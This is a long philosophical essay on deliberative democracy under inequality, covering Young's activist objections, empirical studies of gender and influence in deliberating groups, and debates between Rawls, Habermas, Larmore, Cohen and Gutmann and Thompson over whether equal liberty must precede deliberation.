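If deliberation works badly among unequal people, it is unclear whether someone who cares about justice should take part in it. Deliberative democrats say that under favourable conditions people should settle their differences by persuasion alone. In *Deliberation Before The Revolution*, Fung (2005) asks whether their theory also tells people how to behave when conditions are less favourable.

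Young's "Activist Challenges to Deliberative Democracy" (2001), published in Portuguese as *Desafios ativistas à democracia deliberativa* (2014), addresses this question through a dialogue between a deliberative democrat and an activist. The deliberative democrat wants opponents to reason with one another until they reach a policy that all can accept, while the activist prefers protest, such as picketing. Young says that neither character speaks for her and that democracies need both.

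The activist first objects that deliberation is what elites do behind closed doors. His example is the World Trade Organization's 1999 meeting in Seattle, where officials discussed trade rules for the world while protesters filled the streets. The deliberative democrat can agree with him, because a closed meeting isn't democratic even though it may be deliberative. She would protest against it too.

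He then objects to meetings that are formally open. In the 1990s, Oregon consulted the public about its health programme for people on low incomes. Young reports that, according to critics, the participants were largely white, middle-class and healthy. To attend a public hearing, a person has to know about it, get time off work, find childcare and understand how hearings work. The deliberative democrat accepts this too, but thinks people who want more inclusive meetings should go in and argue for them.

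So far, the two disagree mainly about tactics, but the activist's next objection is harder to answer. Young imagines a county welfare department after the United States Congress cut back poor families' entitlement to assistance in 1996. With the best intentions, the department sets up an advisory council and invites welfare recipients and an anti-poverty group to join. They refuse because the council can discuss where to put welfare offices but can't open more of them, and can discuss how to run childcare assistance but not who is eligible or how much money there is. Even if everyone on the council could speak freely and equally, the activists think the results would be unjust, because Congress and the state have already ruled out the just ones.

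Young thinks deliberative democrats have no satisfactory answer to this as long as they work within official policymaking. She recommends separate forums, mostly outside official institutions and even opposed to them, where people can question the basic structure of the economy and society.

The activist is suspicious even of inclusive deliberation, because people bring to it what Young calls a hegemonic discourse, a set of assumptions about how society works that most people share whatever their position. In debates about poverty, for example, people disagree over whether to blame individuals or schools, but nearly all assume that poor people need to become better suited to the labour market. If everyone takes that for granted, they can agree on a policy that keeps an unjust arrangement going and believe they agreed freely. Young points out that Habermas wrote about "systematically distorted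 communication" in 1970, and she is disappointed that *Between Facts and Norms* barely discusses it.

The activist could argue in two ways that such a consensus is false. He might say that people would not have agreed if they had known about other ways to organise work. This argument appeals to a better deliberation, so Habermas could accept it. Or he might say that the policy leaves many people unable to use their abilities, whatever they think of it, which appeals to Young's own account of oppression. Young writes that a false consensus can conceal the continuation of power and *injustice*, which suggests that she relies at least partly on that account. But if the activist relies on it, critics can reply that he may be wrong about what is unjust, and that by refusing to deliberate he avoids the people most likely to tell him so.

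Levinson complains that the dialogue is lopsided, because the deliberative democrat has to reconsider her views while the activist has much less to learn. She also thinks Young exaggerates the conflict between the two. In 2001, for example, members of Act-Up, a group that campaigned for cheaper AIDS drugs, staged a "die-in" to protest against the pharmaceutical industry. Two of them wore jackets and ties because they had a meeting afterwards at the office of the US trade representative. Talisse (2005) goes further in *Deliberativist responses to activist challenges*, defending a version of deliberative democracy and raising objections to activism in return.

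Robertson (2001) observes in *Why Can't We Have It All?* that Young examines deliberative democracy mainly as a guide to how citizens should act, much less as a basis for criticising society. This limits what the activist's objections can prove. "Go and reason with the welfare department" may be bad advice, but "people would not accept this welfare system if they could discuss it freely as equals" is still a good criticism. Young would presumably agree, since she concludes that democratic theory should above all expose exclusions and constraints in supposedly fair procedures.

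### Who talks, and who has influence

Researchers can test Young's claim that people who are formally equal still have unequal influence. *Gender Inequality in Deliberative Participation* (Karpowitz, Mendelberg and Shaker, 2012) did so with 470 people in 94 groups of five. The researchers randomly varied the number of women in each group, from none to five, and whether the group decided by majority or had to be unanimous. The participants would later earn money by correcting spelling mistakes. Before they knew what the task was, they had to choose the "most just" principle for dividing the group's earnings. They could let everyone keep what they earned, guarantee a minimum income or share everything equally. The groups talked for about 25 minutes on average, and the researchers recorded how long each person spoke.

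If everyone in a group of five spoke equally, each would have 20 per cent of the talking time. Karpowitz and colleagues found these average shares in the mixed groups:

| Women in the group | Majority rule: each man | Majority rule: each woman | Unanimity: each man | Unanimity: each woman |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21.8% | 13.0% | 20.5% | 17.9% |
| 2 | 22.2% | 16.6% | 21.6% | 17.6% |
| 3 | 25.5% | 16.3% | 24.0% | 17.3% |
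| 4 | 18.3% | 20.4% | 28.9% | 17.8% |

The gap in men's favour was statistically significant in five of the eight conditions: with one, two or three women under majority rule, and with three or four under unanimity. A lone woman in a group that decided by majority spoke about 60 per cent as much as each of the men. The difference was much smaller under unanimity, perhaps because the group needed her vote. But unanimity also encouraged a lone man to talk, and he took up nearly 29 per cent of the time in groups with four women.

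Karpowitz and colleagues predicted most of this pattern, but not the large gap in majority-rule groups with three women. They suggest that women may need more than a bare majority to overcome their disadvantage, or that the result is noise. Noise is quite possible, since each condition had only six to ten groups.

The women still spoke less after the researchers took into account how egalitarian each person was beforehand and whether that person already agreed with most of the group. The researchers did this to check whether the women spoke less because they cared more about equality and somebody had already said what they wanted to say.

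The researchers also asked each participant to name the most influential member of the group. Nearly 70 per cent of the women received no votes, compared with just over 60 per cent of all participants. People who talked more got more votes, and once the researchers allowed for talking time, the difference between men and women was small and uncertain. So women's lower influence seems to have come mostly from speaking less. This part of the evidence is weaker because the researchers did not randomly assign how much each person talked, and some people may have talked more because the others already deferred to them.

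These results support Young's account of internal exclusion, since every woman in the study had a seat, a vote and the same instructions as the men. But they come from unmoderated discussions in two places in the United States. The researchers recruited only white, non-Hispanic participants because studying race as well would have required many more groups.

Other evidence is more favourable to deliberation. In a Deliberative Poll, a format developed by the political scientist James Fishkin, a random sample of citizens reads balanced briefing materials, discusses an issue in small groups with trained moderators and questions experts. Organisers survey the participants before and after. Fishkin and his co-authors, quoted by Karpowitz and colleagues, claim that well-designed deliberation can prevent inequalities in the wider society from distorting the process. In *Deliberative Distortions?*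 (2022), Robert Luskin, Gaurav Sood, Fishkin and Kyu Hahn looked for domination in 21 such polls. For each of 2,601 combinations of group and issue, they checked whether the group's average opinion moved towards the initial views of its socially advantaged members. They found no strong or regular movement in that direction.

The two sets of findings conflict less than they seem to. Karpowitz and colleagues measured who talked and who seemed influential, and deliberately left aside whose preferences won. Luskin and his co-authors measured whose opinions the group moved towards. Men could easily do most of the talking without changing many minds, especially if participants learn more from the briefing materials than from one another. The moderators may also have made a difference by inviting quiet people to speak. Neither study randomly assigned which groups had a moderator, so comparing the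 two can't show how much moderation helps.

Even the favourable result would not reassure Young's activist. If the briefing materials leave out every option that would cost rich people much, the rich can benefit without anyone's opinion moving towards theirs. Young criticised Fishkin's 1996 citizens' forum on similar grounds, saying that it took for granted the same limits on policy as Congress and the major media. Shared assumptions are even harder to detect, because a survey won't record a change of opinion about something that nobody questioned before or after deliberating.

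These studies also don't show whether a group's decision was just. If the only woman in a group had 13 per cent of the talking time, there is reason to distrust the principle the group chose, but her share of the time doesn't show which principle it should have chosen. One could ask what the group would have decided if everyone had spoken equally, or judge its choice by an independent standard.

Even an organiser who only wants equal speaking time has to choose a decision rule before anyone speaks. According to the results of Karpowitz and colleagues, unanimity works better for this in a group with one woman, and majority rule works better in a group with four. The participants could discuss which rule to use, but they would need a rule for deciding that too.

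## The objection that free and equal deliberation presupposes equal liberty

Any deliberation needs some rules before it starts. Needing voting rules in advance is mostly a nuisance, but needing freedom in advance threatens the claim that deliberation is what makes outcomes just. If a discussion is ideal only when everyone in it is free and equal, then people apparently ought to be free and equal before any discussion begins. Young accepted something like this when she wrote that ideal deliberation starts from justice, but Habermas did not, so most of the debate is about him.

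### The argument in steps

The objection runs as follows:

1. An outcome is just because ideal deliberation would lead to it.
2. Deliberation is ideal only if the participants have equal liberty.
3. Equal liberty is a requirement of justice.
4. If equal liberty is just because ideal deliberation would lead to it, the explanation is circular, since by step 2 nobody can say what ideal deliberation is without mentioning equal liberty.
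5. If equal liberty is just for some other reason, that reason is an independent standard of justice, and step 1 is not true of everything that is just.
6. So the claim in step 1 is either circular or, at least for equal liberty, false.

Suppose a village assembly lets only men speak, and someone asks why that is unjust. A defender of step 1 answers that people in an ideal deliberation would reject the rule. But the ideal deliberation includes women on equal terms, and the questioner can ask why. The defender might say that leaving women out would be unjust, but that is what the questioner asked them to explain. Or the defender might say that women have as much claim to a hearing as men, whatever any discussion concludes, but then the discussion isn't what makes their exclusion unjust.

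The objection matters for people who think, as Habermas did, that a norm's rightness consists in the agreement it would receive. It has no force against people who use deliberation only to find out what is just. A doctor needs a working thermometer to measure a fever, and this isn't circular because the thermometer doesn't cause the fever.

Steps 2 and 3 are easier to doubt than they look. A discussion needs free speech, but people can still debate in a country that forbids them to worship, so step 2 may be true of only some basic liberties. And the freedoms people need in order to argue may be requirements of good argument and not of justice, in which case a discussion could need them without anyone being owed them.

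### Rawls and Habermas in 1995

In March 1995, *The Journal of Philosophy* printed Habermas's criticism of Rawls together with Rawls's reply. Habermas thought Rawls let the philosopher decide too much. Rawls imagines an *original position*, in which people who do not know their own talents or their idea of a good life choose principles of justice for their society. They choose equal basic liberties first, and these liberties limit what real citizens may decide. Habermas objected that citizens find their most important rights already in place and cannot see those rights as something they made themselves. He had also said that no detailed principles for distributing goods apply everywhere and at all times, and that Rawls, in proposing his, was "speaking as a citizen of the United States".

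Rawls replied that Habermas's theory is also substantive, meaning that it depends on views about what people are entitled to and not only on how they decide. In *Procedure in Substance and Substance in Procedure*, Gledhill (2011) separates two arguments in this reply. One starts from Habermas's claim that public discussion is sure to have reasonable results only to the extent that it meets the conditions of ideal discourse. Rawls pointed out that these conditions have content of their own, so the results depend on something the discussion has not produced.

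Rawls also considered whether Habermas could instead defend the weaker claim that good procedures make laws legitimate. He thought this would not help, because a properly passed law is legitimate only if the constitution behind it is just enough, and if a legislature keeps adding unjust laws, the results will eventually be too unjust to be legitimate.

Rawls followed the philosopher Joshua Cohen in arguing against Stuart Hampshire, who thought it unrealistic to expect people to agree on what justice demands beyond fair procedures. Rawls and Cohen answer that whether a procedure is just depends partly on its outcomes. If nine neighbours regularly vote to make the tenth pay for everything, their voting rule is hardly fair to her, even though she has one vote like everyone else.

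Habermas, in *The Inclusion of the Other*, answered that Rawls had misunderstood what he meant by "procedure". He meant a practice of argument set up so that people have reason to think its results rationally acceptable, not just a neutral way to settle disputes, like tossing a coin. Gledhill agrees that Rawls missed this, and adds that the two men used the word "justice" differently. Rawls used it for how institutions distribute rights and benefits, and Habermas for the validity of norms, which he compares to the truth of statements. But Gledhill grants Rawls that Habermas's procedure relies on a value, that of people freely making their own laws as equals. The remaining dispute is whether this value needs separate principles to protect it, or whether the practice of argument already contains them.

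Rawls's reply therefore supports step 2 (ideal deliberation requires equal liberty) but does not settle step 3 (equal liberty is a requirement of justice). The conditions of argument may bind people only while they argue, as the rules of chess bind only players. Anyone defending step 3 still has to explain why people who make laws for others should care whether those others could agree to them.

### Larmore on respect for persons

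Charles Larmore (1999), in *The Moral Basis of Political Liberalism*, raises this question about Habermas's discourse principle (D), which requires that everyone possibly affected by a norm could agree to it. Habermas held that D is normative but has no moral content, and that citizens who govern themselves need no other principle in advance. Larmore finds this distinction between normative and moral feeble. He points out that the idea that authority comes from the people doesn't lead to D on its own, since modern dictators also claim to act on the people's will. Something else has to explain why a law is the people's own only if each of them could accept it.

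Larmore finds two explanations in Habermas and rejects both. The first is that religion and metaphysics have lost their rational authority, so citizens have to be the source of their own laws. Larmore thinks that reasonable people still disagree about religion, and that nobody has shown religious belief to be irrational. Even if somebody had, D would not follow, because people could instead organise politics around the greatest general welfare, or conclude that the problem of living together can't be solved without religion. The second explanation is only that people disagree about religion. But disagreement is a reason to keep religion out of the constitution only for someone who already thinks that a constitution must be acceptable to everybody, which is what D was supposed to explain.

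The other explanation is that D is part of the very idea of discussing norms with other people. Larmore doubts that such a strong principle follows from that idea alone. Many people, including Larmore, believe that some moral norms apply to everyone, even to those who would never accept them. They can deny D and still discuss norms well.

Larmore's own explanation is respect for persons. States back their laws with force, and force can't be wrong in itself, or there could be no states. But people can think and act for reasons, and someone who makes them obey by threats alone uses that ability only to frighten them. Respecting them means requiring that the rules they have to obey be as justifiable to them as to the people who enforce the rules. On this view, citizens look for common ground because they respect one another, rather than discovering that they share this respect once they start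 looking. Respect also limits what counts as agreement. The test is what people would accept if they were both reasonable and committed to equal respect, so a man who rejects any constitution that lets his neighbours vote can't veto it.

If Larmore is right, Habermas's theory depends on each person's right to live only under political principles whose justification that person can rationally accept. Democratic decisions cannot create this right because it determines which decisions count as democratic.

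Habermas replied to an earlier version of this criticism in the postscript to the English translation of *Between Facts and Norms*. He argued that people first grant one another liberties when they form a political community, and that their rights against the state they set up develop later from those liberties, so these rights are not prior to democracy. Larmore answers that these citizens, whom Habermas describes as "recognizing one another as equals", can't have acquired that recognition from the community, because they need it to form a community of this kind.

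Larmore's answer seems correct, but it supports a weaker conclusion than the objection needs. He accepts steps 3 and 5, but his independent standard is a right to justification, which does not by itself give a person freedom of worship, property rights, or any other particular constitutional liberty. Larmore thinks the familiar liberties draw on the right to respect, but a deliberative democrat could say that working out how they do so is the purpose of ideal deliberation.

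Larmore admits that an argument from respect for persons cannot persuade people who reject such respect. Habermas wanted a principle that anybody who argues seriously is committed to. Larmore thinks that people can reason well, converse in good faith and still reject respect for persons, so liberal democracy appeals only to those who happen to be committed to it.

Christoph Menke generalises the problem. *Equal consideration of all* (Fritsch, 2006) summarises his argument that any attempt to justify equality as the most basic norm leads to a circle or an endless regress. To justify a norm is to show that everyone has reason to accept it, and anyone who looks for such a justification is already treating everyone as equal. Menke wants to keep equality, but he thinks its justification lies in the complaints of particular people whom a society has failed to take into account. He concludes that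 equality cannot always take priority over understanding those people on their own terms.

### Peter on how much equality to require

Larmore doesn't say how equal people must be before their discussion counts. In *The Political Egalitarian's Dilemma*, the philosopher Fabienne Peter argues that deliberative democrats have no good answer to this question. She criticizes Cohen's claim that properly constrained deliberation is both necessary and sufficient for legitimacy.

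Peter compares two ways to define political equality. A weak criterion requires that everybody have the same general means. She models it on Rawls's *primary goods*, such as basic rights, income and access to offices, which citizens need whatever they want from life. A strong criterion is about what people can actually do with these means, as in the economist Amartya Sen's *capability approach*.

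Suppose a country debates in its majority language, which a tenth of its citizens speak badly. Under the weak criterion this is acceptable, because those citizens are allowed to speak and vote like anyone else. But they will have little influence, and a law that harms them may pass as legitimate. Under the strong criterion, the country must first make them effective speakers, perhaps by giving their children compulsory schooling in the majority language. But they may most want to debate whether their children should go to such schools, and the country would have decided that before the debate began.

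Peter finds this problem in Jack Knight and James Johnson's list of politically relevant capabilities. The list includes the capacity to form authentic preferences, because poor people may learn to want only what they can get. To guarantee that capacity in advance, somebody has to decide which preferences are inauthentic. Knight and Johnson also propose education to help minorities express their concerns, and Peter replies that a minority will then find it harder to complain of cultural bias in that education. The strong criterion can bring people into the discussion on terms set by the groups that already dominate it.

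Peter concludes that deliberative democrats have to trade one aim off against the other, and she sees important reasons to prefer the weak criterion. Amy Gutmann and Dennis Thompson would leave the conditions of deliberation open to later revision. Peter agrees that there is no other way to proceed, but any particular decision is still made under the conditions in place at the time, which may have been too weak or too strong.

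Peter is writing about legitimacy in real democracies, so a defender of ideal deliberation could reply that the schools don't matter, because we only have to imagine participants who speak equally well. But the defender must say how they came to speak equally well. Perhaps the minority learned the majority's language, or everyone learned both. People with different schooling may want different things, so these two ideal discussions could lead to different results, even though both would be free and equal. Step 2 therefore matters, because what ideal deliberation would decide may depend on which version of equality the theorist builds into it.

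### Habermas on rights and self-rule

In his fullest reply, Habermas argues that we don't have to choose between deriving equal liberty from deliberation and placing it above deliberation. He wanted to settle an old dispute over whether individual rights or the will of the people comes first. If rights come first, citizens have to obey laws they did not give themselves. In a passage that Larmore quotes, Habermas objects to imposing human rights on a democratic people paternalistically, however good the moral case for them. If the will of the people comes first, a majority can vote away a minority's freedom.

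Habermas thinks private and public autonomy are *co-original*, meaning that each presupposes the other and both have the same source. Private autonomy is the freedom to live one's own life within the law without having to justify it to others. Public autonomy is making the laws together. Public autonomy needs private autonomy because people whom officials can arrest or evict at will are in no position to oppose the government. Private autonomy also needs public autonomy, because citizens have to decide what equal freedom amounts to. For example, women have to be able to say for themselves whether a ban on night work for women protects them or keeps them out of good jobs.

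Mutual support would not be enough to answer the objection. Two people who vouch for each other may both be lying. So the important part of Habermas's claim is the common source, which he finds in the application of D to the form of modern law. His argument is roughly this:

1. People want to regulate their life together by law.
2. Law governs what people do and leaves their motives alone. A driver has to stop at a red light, but she need not agree with the rule, and where the law forbids nothing she may do as she likes without explaining herself. So anyone who lives under modern law has some area of free choice, and has it as a holder of rights.
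3. The form of law doesn't determine how these areas compare. A legal code could give nobles wide freedoms and servants almost none.
4. By D, a legal norm is valid only if everyone affected could agree to it in rational discourse. The servants would have no good reason to agree to less freedom than the nobles, so the liberties must be equal.
5. People need to discuss which norms everyone could agree to, so they also need equal rights to take part in making the law.

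The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the argument as hard to follow. Its conclusion is a system of rights in five categories:

1. Rights to the greatest possible measure of equal individual liberties.
2. Rights that settle who is a member of the legal community.
3. Rights to go to court and to have the law's protection.
4. Rights to an equal opportunity to take part in the discussions and decisions through which citizens make law.
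5. Rights to the social, technological and ecological conditions of life that people need in order to have an equal chance to use their other rights.

The citizens of each country have to decide which specific rights fall under these categories, for example whether equal individual liberties include the right to own a gun.

Habermas accepts step 2 of the objection but rejects the choice between steps 4 and 5. He holds that citizens grant one another equal liberty by undertaking to govern themselves through law, so it is neither the result of a vote nor given to them by a philosopher. In *Political Theory and Social Practices*, Gledhill concludes that this lets Habermas handle the problem better than Rawls does. On Gledhill's reading, Habermas only uncovers principles already implicit in what citizens do, whereas Rawls starts from a substantive picture of a just society.

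The derivation is still only as strong as D. The form of law provides some liberty but does not make it equal. Equality comes from counting the servants' refusal as much as anyone else's, and Larmore asked why it should count that much. Larmore also thinks "co-original" is misleading, because Habermas ultimately justifies rights by the way they embody self-rule, which puts self-rule first.

The form of law and equality also do not explain why liberty must be the "greatest possible". A law that forbids everybody to practise any religion leaves everybody with the same liberty, so if it is unjust, something else must explain why. Believers could refuse to accept the law, but then the explanation is again that their acceptance matters.

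The system of rights is also about legitimate law, whereas step 1 is about justice. For moral norms, Habermas relies on his earlier claim that the rules of argument are not moral rules. That amounts to denying step 3, at least for the equal freedoms people have inside a discussion. He can then say, without circularity, that ideal deliberation starts from rules of argument and arrives at equal liberty as a moral norm for life outside the discussion. The problem with this reply is that the rules of argument are not enough to reach that result, since the derivation of U also needed D.

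### Michelman on who makes the first rules

Habermas's derivation concerns rights that citizens would have to grant one another, but a real constitution begins with a particular meeting. In the late 1990s, the American constitutional lawyer Frank Michelman argued that no such meeting can satisfy Habermas's theory. If a law is legitimate only when people make it by a democratic procedure, then the laws that set up the procedure need to be democratic too. These include laws about who may vote, how elections work, who may speak, and who may own a newspaper. Making them democratically would require an earlier procedure, which would need its own laws, and so on without end.

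The convention that drafted the United States Constitution in 1787 consisted entirely of white men. If they had tried to be more democratic by first holding a vote on who should attend, they would still have had to decide who could vote. At some point, a group of people has to start without being democratically authorized to do so.

In a 2001 essay on constitutional democracy, Habermas answered Michelman partly by arguing that the founders can work out the system of rights before they decide anything. They do this by thinking through what they would need in order to govern themselves by law. They don't have to enact the rights first, just as people don't have to pass a law before they can work out what counts as a promise.

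The other part of Habermas's answer is that a constitution is a project that one generation begins and later ones continue. The founders of 1787 left most people out, but women and the descendants of slaves eventually won the vote by appealing to principles of equality that the founders had professed. Later citizens can therefore see themselves as continuing and correcting the same project. Stopping the regress doesn't require a perfectly democratic first step, because legitimacy also depends on the corrections still to come.

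Habermas gave Menke a similar answer, which Fritsch reports. He held that the historical exclusion of women, people without property and others has causes for historians to investigate, and does not reveal a contradiction in the idea of equality. He described the gradual correction of such exclusions as a "learning process", and pointed out that excluded people rely on norms of equality when they demand to be let in. Fritsch accepts much of this but thinks the problem persists, because any institution has to embody a particular interpretation of equality, and the people inside it may not notice whom that interpretation leaves out.

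The difficulty in Habermas's answer is the word "learning". Giving women the vote was learning, while taking it away again would presumably be a mistake, even if a later generation did it calmly and followed the proper procedures. To tell the two apart, Habermas needs a standard that stays the same while constitutions change. His standard is that a better constitution comes closer to including everyone as equals. He would readily concede that this standard is independent of every actual deliberation. But he can't justify it by saying that the learning process leads to it, because the process only counts as learning if it brings constitutions closer to meeting that standard.

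The answer to Michelman is therefore stronger politically than philosophically. It gives people a good reason to work with the constitution they live under, even if its origins were undemocratic. On this account, the regress is not vicious in practice, but that does not explain why constitutions should move toward equality.

### Worship and intimate life

Even if deliberation required the liberties that people use in debate, other liberties would still need a separate explanation. Imagine a country that bans a small religion's rites, including those that believers perform at home. Believers may still speak, vote, stand for office and campaign against the ban. It is hard to say how the ban harms the debate. One could argue that people under such pressure will not speak freely. That may often be true, but the argument makes the wrong of the ban depend on its effects on debate. Most people would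 think that the ban wrongs the believers even if they still speak without fear.

Cohen addresses cases like this in "Procedure and Substance in Deliberative Democracy" (1996). He describes an ideal procedure in which participants regard one another as free and equal, know that reasonable people have different religions and philosophies, and defend proposals with reasons that the others have reason to accept. He contrasts this with *aggregative* democracy, which gives everyone's preferences equal consideration whatever their content. A racist law can pass an aggregative test if enough people want it, but it fails in Cohen's procedure because its supporters can't give a reason that the people it harms could accept.

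Peter reports three principles that Cohen draws from this ideal. *Deliberative inclusion* requires people to justify their views to others. The principle of the *common good* requires those justifications to appeal to more than private interests. *Participation* requires equal rights to vote, associate, speak and hold office, together with "equal opportunities for effective influence". Only this last principle is about liberties people need for politics, while freedom of worship comes from deliberative inclusion.

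Cohen's argument for religious liberty is roughly that people who want to ban a prayer must offer a reason that believers, as reasonable people, could recognise as strong enough to override a duty to pray. Believers regard their religious duties as overriding, so the law cannot treat this duty as a preference that a little convenience outweighs. They could not accept "your religion is false" or "most of us dislike it" as a sufficient reason. They could accept a ban on a rite that injured children, because they can see why the law protects children. Without a reason believers could accept, a ban denies them equal standing as citizens, because it treats them as people who are owed no acceptable justification.

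The argument is harder to apply to intimate life, because two men who live together do not usually think they have an overriding duty to do so. To cover them, the argument needs the broader premise that people can have very strong reasons to run their own intimate lives, whether or not they see doing so as a duty. Given that premise, "our scripture forbids it" fails as a reason for a ban, just as "your religion is false" did. A claim that such households harm children would be the right kind of reason, and the couple's defenders would have to answer it with evidence.

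Cohen argues that a free and equal society would protect even liberties that its debates could do without, because these liberties follow from a limit on the reasons that deliberators may use. His argument does not depend on the liberties being useful for deliberation. He accepts that ideal deliberation has substantive content, but denies that this content comes from outside the deliberative ideal.

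A zealot poses a problem for this reply. He says that he has an overriding religious duty to suppress heresy, and that no one has given him a strong enough reason to tolerate it. If every sincere refusal counted, he could block religious freedom just as believers in the small religion could block the ban. Cohen has to say that the zealot's refusal is unreasonable because the zealot won't live with others on terms that they could accept as equals. This is plausible, but it puts equality into the definition of a reasonable person, so Cohen relies on much the same commitment as Larmore.

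Cohen reaches his conclusion about religious liberty without anyone deliberating, since one person alone can ask whether believers could accept any reason for the ban. The test still refers to the people affected, so it is not independent of ideal deliberation in the way that a utilitarian's test would be. But the acceptability of reasons seems to explain why the ban is unjust, and discussion seems to be mainly a way to find out which reasons are acceptable. Habermas's point that people work out their interests by talking has little force here, since a majority that bans a religion because it thinks the religion's god is false already knows that the believers disagree.

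### Whether the circle is vicious

Free and equal people would probably agree, after discussion, that everyone ought to be free and equal. But suppose the nobles of some country hold that a law is just if nobles would agree to it in free discussion among themselves. When asked why only nobles should take part, they discuss it sincerely and agree that only nobles are fit to. Their procedure supports itself just as well as ideal deliberation does. So equal liberty can't be just because ideal deliberation would endorse it. That explanation is circular, and the nobles could give the same one for their privileges.

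Deliberation's endorsement of equal liberty has some value, because a procedure can also fail to support itself. If free and equal people would always decide, on reflection, to hand every decision over to experts, it would be odd to keep regarding their free and equal discussion as the source of justice. A theorist who already accepts equality for other reasons therefore learns something when the discussion supports it. Similarly, a witness becomes a little more credible when her story has no contradictions, although the story could still be false.

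Habermas might say that the nobles cheat by excluding their servants from the discussion, since trying to justify their rule to the servants would require listening to their answers. But the nobles can decline to try, like the landlord who never argues about evictions. If declining wrongs the servants, then people owe one another justifications whether or not they have begun to argue, and this duty does not come from arguing.

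So a deliberative democrat would probably do best to give up step 1 in its unrestricted form. Ideal deliberation could still settle what is just in everything except the commitment that gives it its authority. How much this concedes depends on how much that commitment includes. A theorist who requires all of Young's conditions beforehand leaves much less for deliberation to decide than one who requires only Larmore's right to justification. People who agreed only on that right would still have to decide together what property anyone may hold, which rites the law must allow, and in what language the schools should teach.

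## Principles of justice fixed in advance but open to revision

If people must be free and equal before they deliberate, somebody has to define what that involves. Most deliberative democrats do not want a philosopher to settle it permanently. One solution is for a society to adopt principles of justice at the outset and let its citizens revise them through deliberation. The principles would limit what a majority can do now without binding every later generation.

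The political theorists Amy Gutmann and Dennis Thompson defend this solution in *Deliberative Democracy Beyond Process* (2002). Gutmann and Thompson start from *reciprocity*, the idea that citizens owe one another justifications for the laws they impose on one another. They argue that reciprocity requires both public deliberation and some principles about what laws may contain, and that people should treat those principles as provisional. They make the same case in a French article, *Pourquoi la démocratie délibérative est-elle différente ?* (2002), and in *What Deliberative Democracy Means*, the first chapter of their book *Why Deliberative Democracy?*

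### Why a fair procedure is not enough

Gutmann and Thompson imagine a majority that passes a law requiring everyone to worship as the majority does. The procedure is public and fair, and the lawmakers answer to the voters. If fair procedures were enough to justify a law, they would justify this one. But the majority cannot justify it to people of another religion, whose personal integrity it attacks.

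A proceduralist could reply that freedom of religion, like free speech, is a condition of a fair procedure. Gutmann and Thompson doubt that any plausible list of such conditions would include it. The minority could argue freely and still be outvoted, as with the ban on a small religion's rites.

More modest proceduralists claim only that a fair vote counts in a law's favour, for instance because it keeps a society stable, and accept that the law may still be unjust. Their view lets the minority complain but gives them no principle to explain what is wrong with the law.

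Gutmann and Thompson therefore add three principles about the content of laws, each of which they derive from reciprocity:

- *Basic liberty* protects each person's integrity, through freedom of speech, religion and conscience, due process and equal protection under the law.
- *Basic opportunity* gives people what they need to choose between good lives, typically adequate health care, education, security, work and income.
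- *Fair opportunity* forbids discrimination in the distribution of scarce and highly valued goods, such as public offices.

This is a long list compared with Larmore's single right, and basic opportunity alone covers much of what political parties argue about. Pure proceduralists object that theorists who write such principles into democracy are deciding what citizens should decide. *What Deliberative Democracy Means* replies that procedures need a moral defence too. If majority rule is better than minority rule, the reason must be something like the freedom and equality of persons, which supports freedom of religion just as well. Procedural principles are therefore no more neutral than the others. This argument doesn't establish how much health care is adequate, which Gutmann and Thompson leave to deliberation.

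They use Oregon's health consultation, which Young discussed for its unrepresentative participants, to show what principles of justice add. In the early 1990s, a state commission ranked treatments for Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes, mainly by cost and benefit. It ranked capping a tooth well above removing an appendix. After a public outcry, the commission held community meetings and revised the list. Some participants objected that any such list made poor people give up treatment so that other poor people could be treated, while nobody else gave up anything. They were relying on a principle of justice that not everyone shared, and asking for a bigger budget, which was not on the agenda.

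The legislature eventually found more money. Gutmann and Thompson credit deliberation, but by their own account the legislators acted when they saw which treatments they would have to cut, and that could have happened without the meetings. The case is better evidence for their claim about principles. The participants objected to the choice itself, and a better-run meeting with the same agenda could not have resolved their objection.

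### What it means for a principle to be provisional

Gutmann and Thompson call a principle *morally provisional* if people may change it in response to new moral arguments, which can draw on new evidence as well as new philosophy. It is *politically provisional* if they may change it in response to new political arguments. The principle stays in force until someone changes it. In an interview with The Hedgehog Review (2001), Gutmann said that at any given time there are some rights a majority may not override, but that people can still challenge how to interpret and apply them.

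Suppose a country's principle of basic liberty lets parents teach their children at home in any way they like. Critics argue that some of these children learn too little to choose between good lives, so the rule violates basic opportunity. If the country accepts this argument, it narrows its principle of basic liberty by relying on its principle of basic opportunity. Gutmann and Thompson think people can challenge any principle in this way, or even several, but not all of them at once, because each challenge must rely on a principle that isn't being challenged.

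They distinguish this from ordinary open-mindedness. A utilitarian may admit that she could be wrong, but if she becomes an egalitarian she has given up her theory. A deliberative democrat can change her mind about basic opportunity without giving up deliberative democracy.

### Whether a revisable principle can limit a majority

A principle can, without contradiction, limit decisions that can change it, because it applies at one time and is revised at another. A chess club can play tonight's tournament under rules that it may change next month. In the same way, the principle of basic liberty can block the worship law this year even though citizens may revise the principle later.

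A harder case is a majority that discusses basic liberty for ten years, decides that the principle should no longer protect worship, and then passes the law restricting it. If deliberation is enough to make the revision valid, the principle has only delayed the law. The revision can be a mistake only if something other than the majority's deliberation makes it one.

Gutmann and Thompson would presumably say that the revised principle violates reciprocity because the majority can't justify it to the minority. But then the limit on the majority is reciprocity, and we can ask whether that is provisional too. They describe reciprocity as the fundamental premise of their theory, and by the test they apply to the utilitarian, replacing a theory's fundamental premise means giving up the theory. People can stop believing in reciprocity, but they would then no longer be deliberative democrats. So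 Gutmann and Thompson can treat basic liberty as provisional only if they hold reciprocity fixed.

"Revise" is also ambiguous. It can mean correcting what one thinks was a mistake, as when a doctor revises a diagnosis, or just changing something, as when a club revises its membership fee. Gutmann and Thompson seem to mean correction. They compare reciprocity in politics to replication in science. Researchers have to repeat an experiment before they can claim a discovery, and citizens have to deliberate before they can claim to have discovered a principle of justice. But repeating an experiment does not make its result true, so if the comparison holds, deliberation does not make principles just.

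In a similar passage in *What Deliberative Democracy Means*, Gutmann and Thompson write that people need not argue about slavery again in every generation, because its rejection has survived past deliberation and there is no reason to think it would fail today. This is a sensible account of why people may treat the question as closed, but it would be an odd account of why slavery is wrong, since slavery was wrong before anyone debated it. On the first reading, Gutmann and Thompson have a standard that is independent of every actual deliberation, and they treat anyone's understanding of it as provisional.

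### Fraser's parity of participation

The main principle of the philosopher Nancy Fraser's theory of justice is *parity of participation*, which requires social arrangements that let everyone take part in social life as peers. She builds her theory around a circularity that she thinks nobody who wants to reform an unjust society by political means can avoid. Simon Thompson examines her theory in *On the Circularity of Democratic Justice*.

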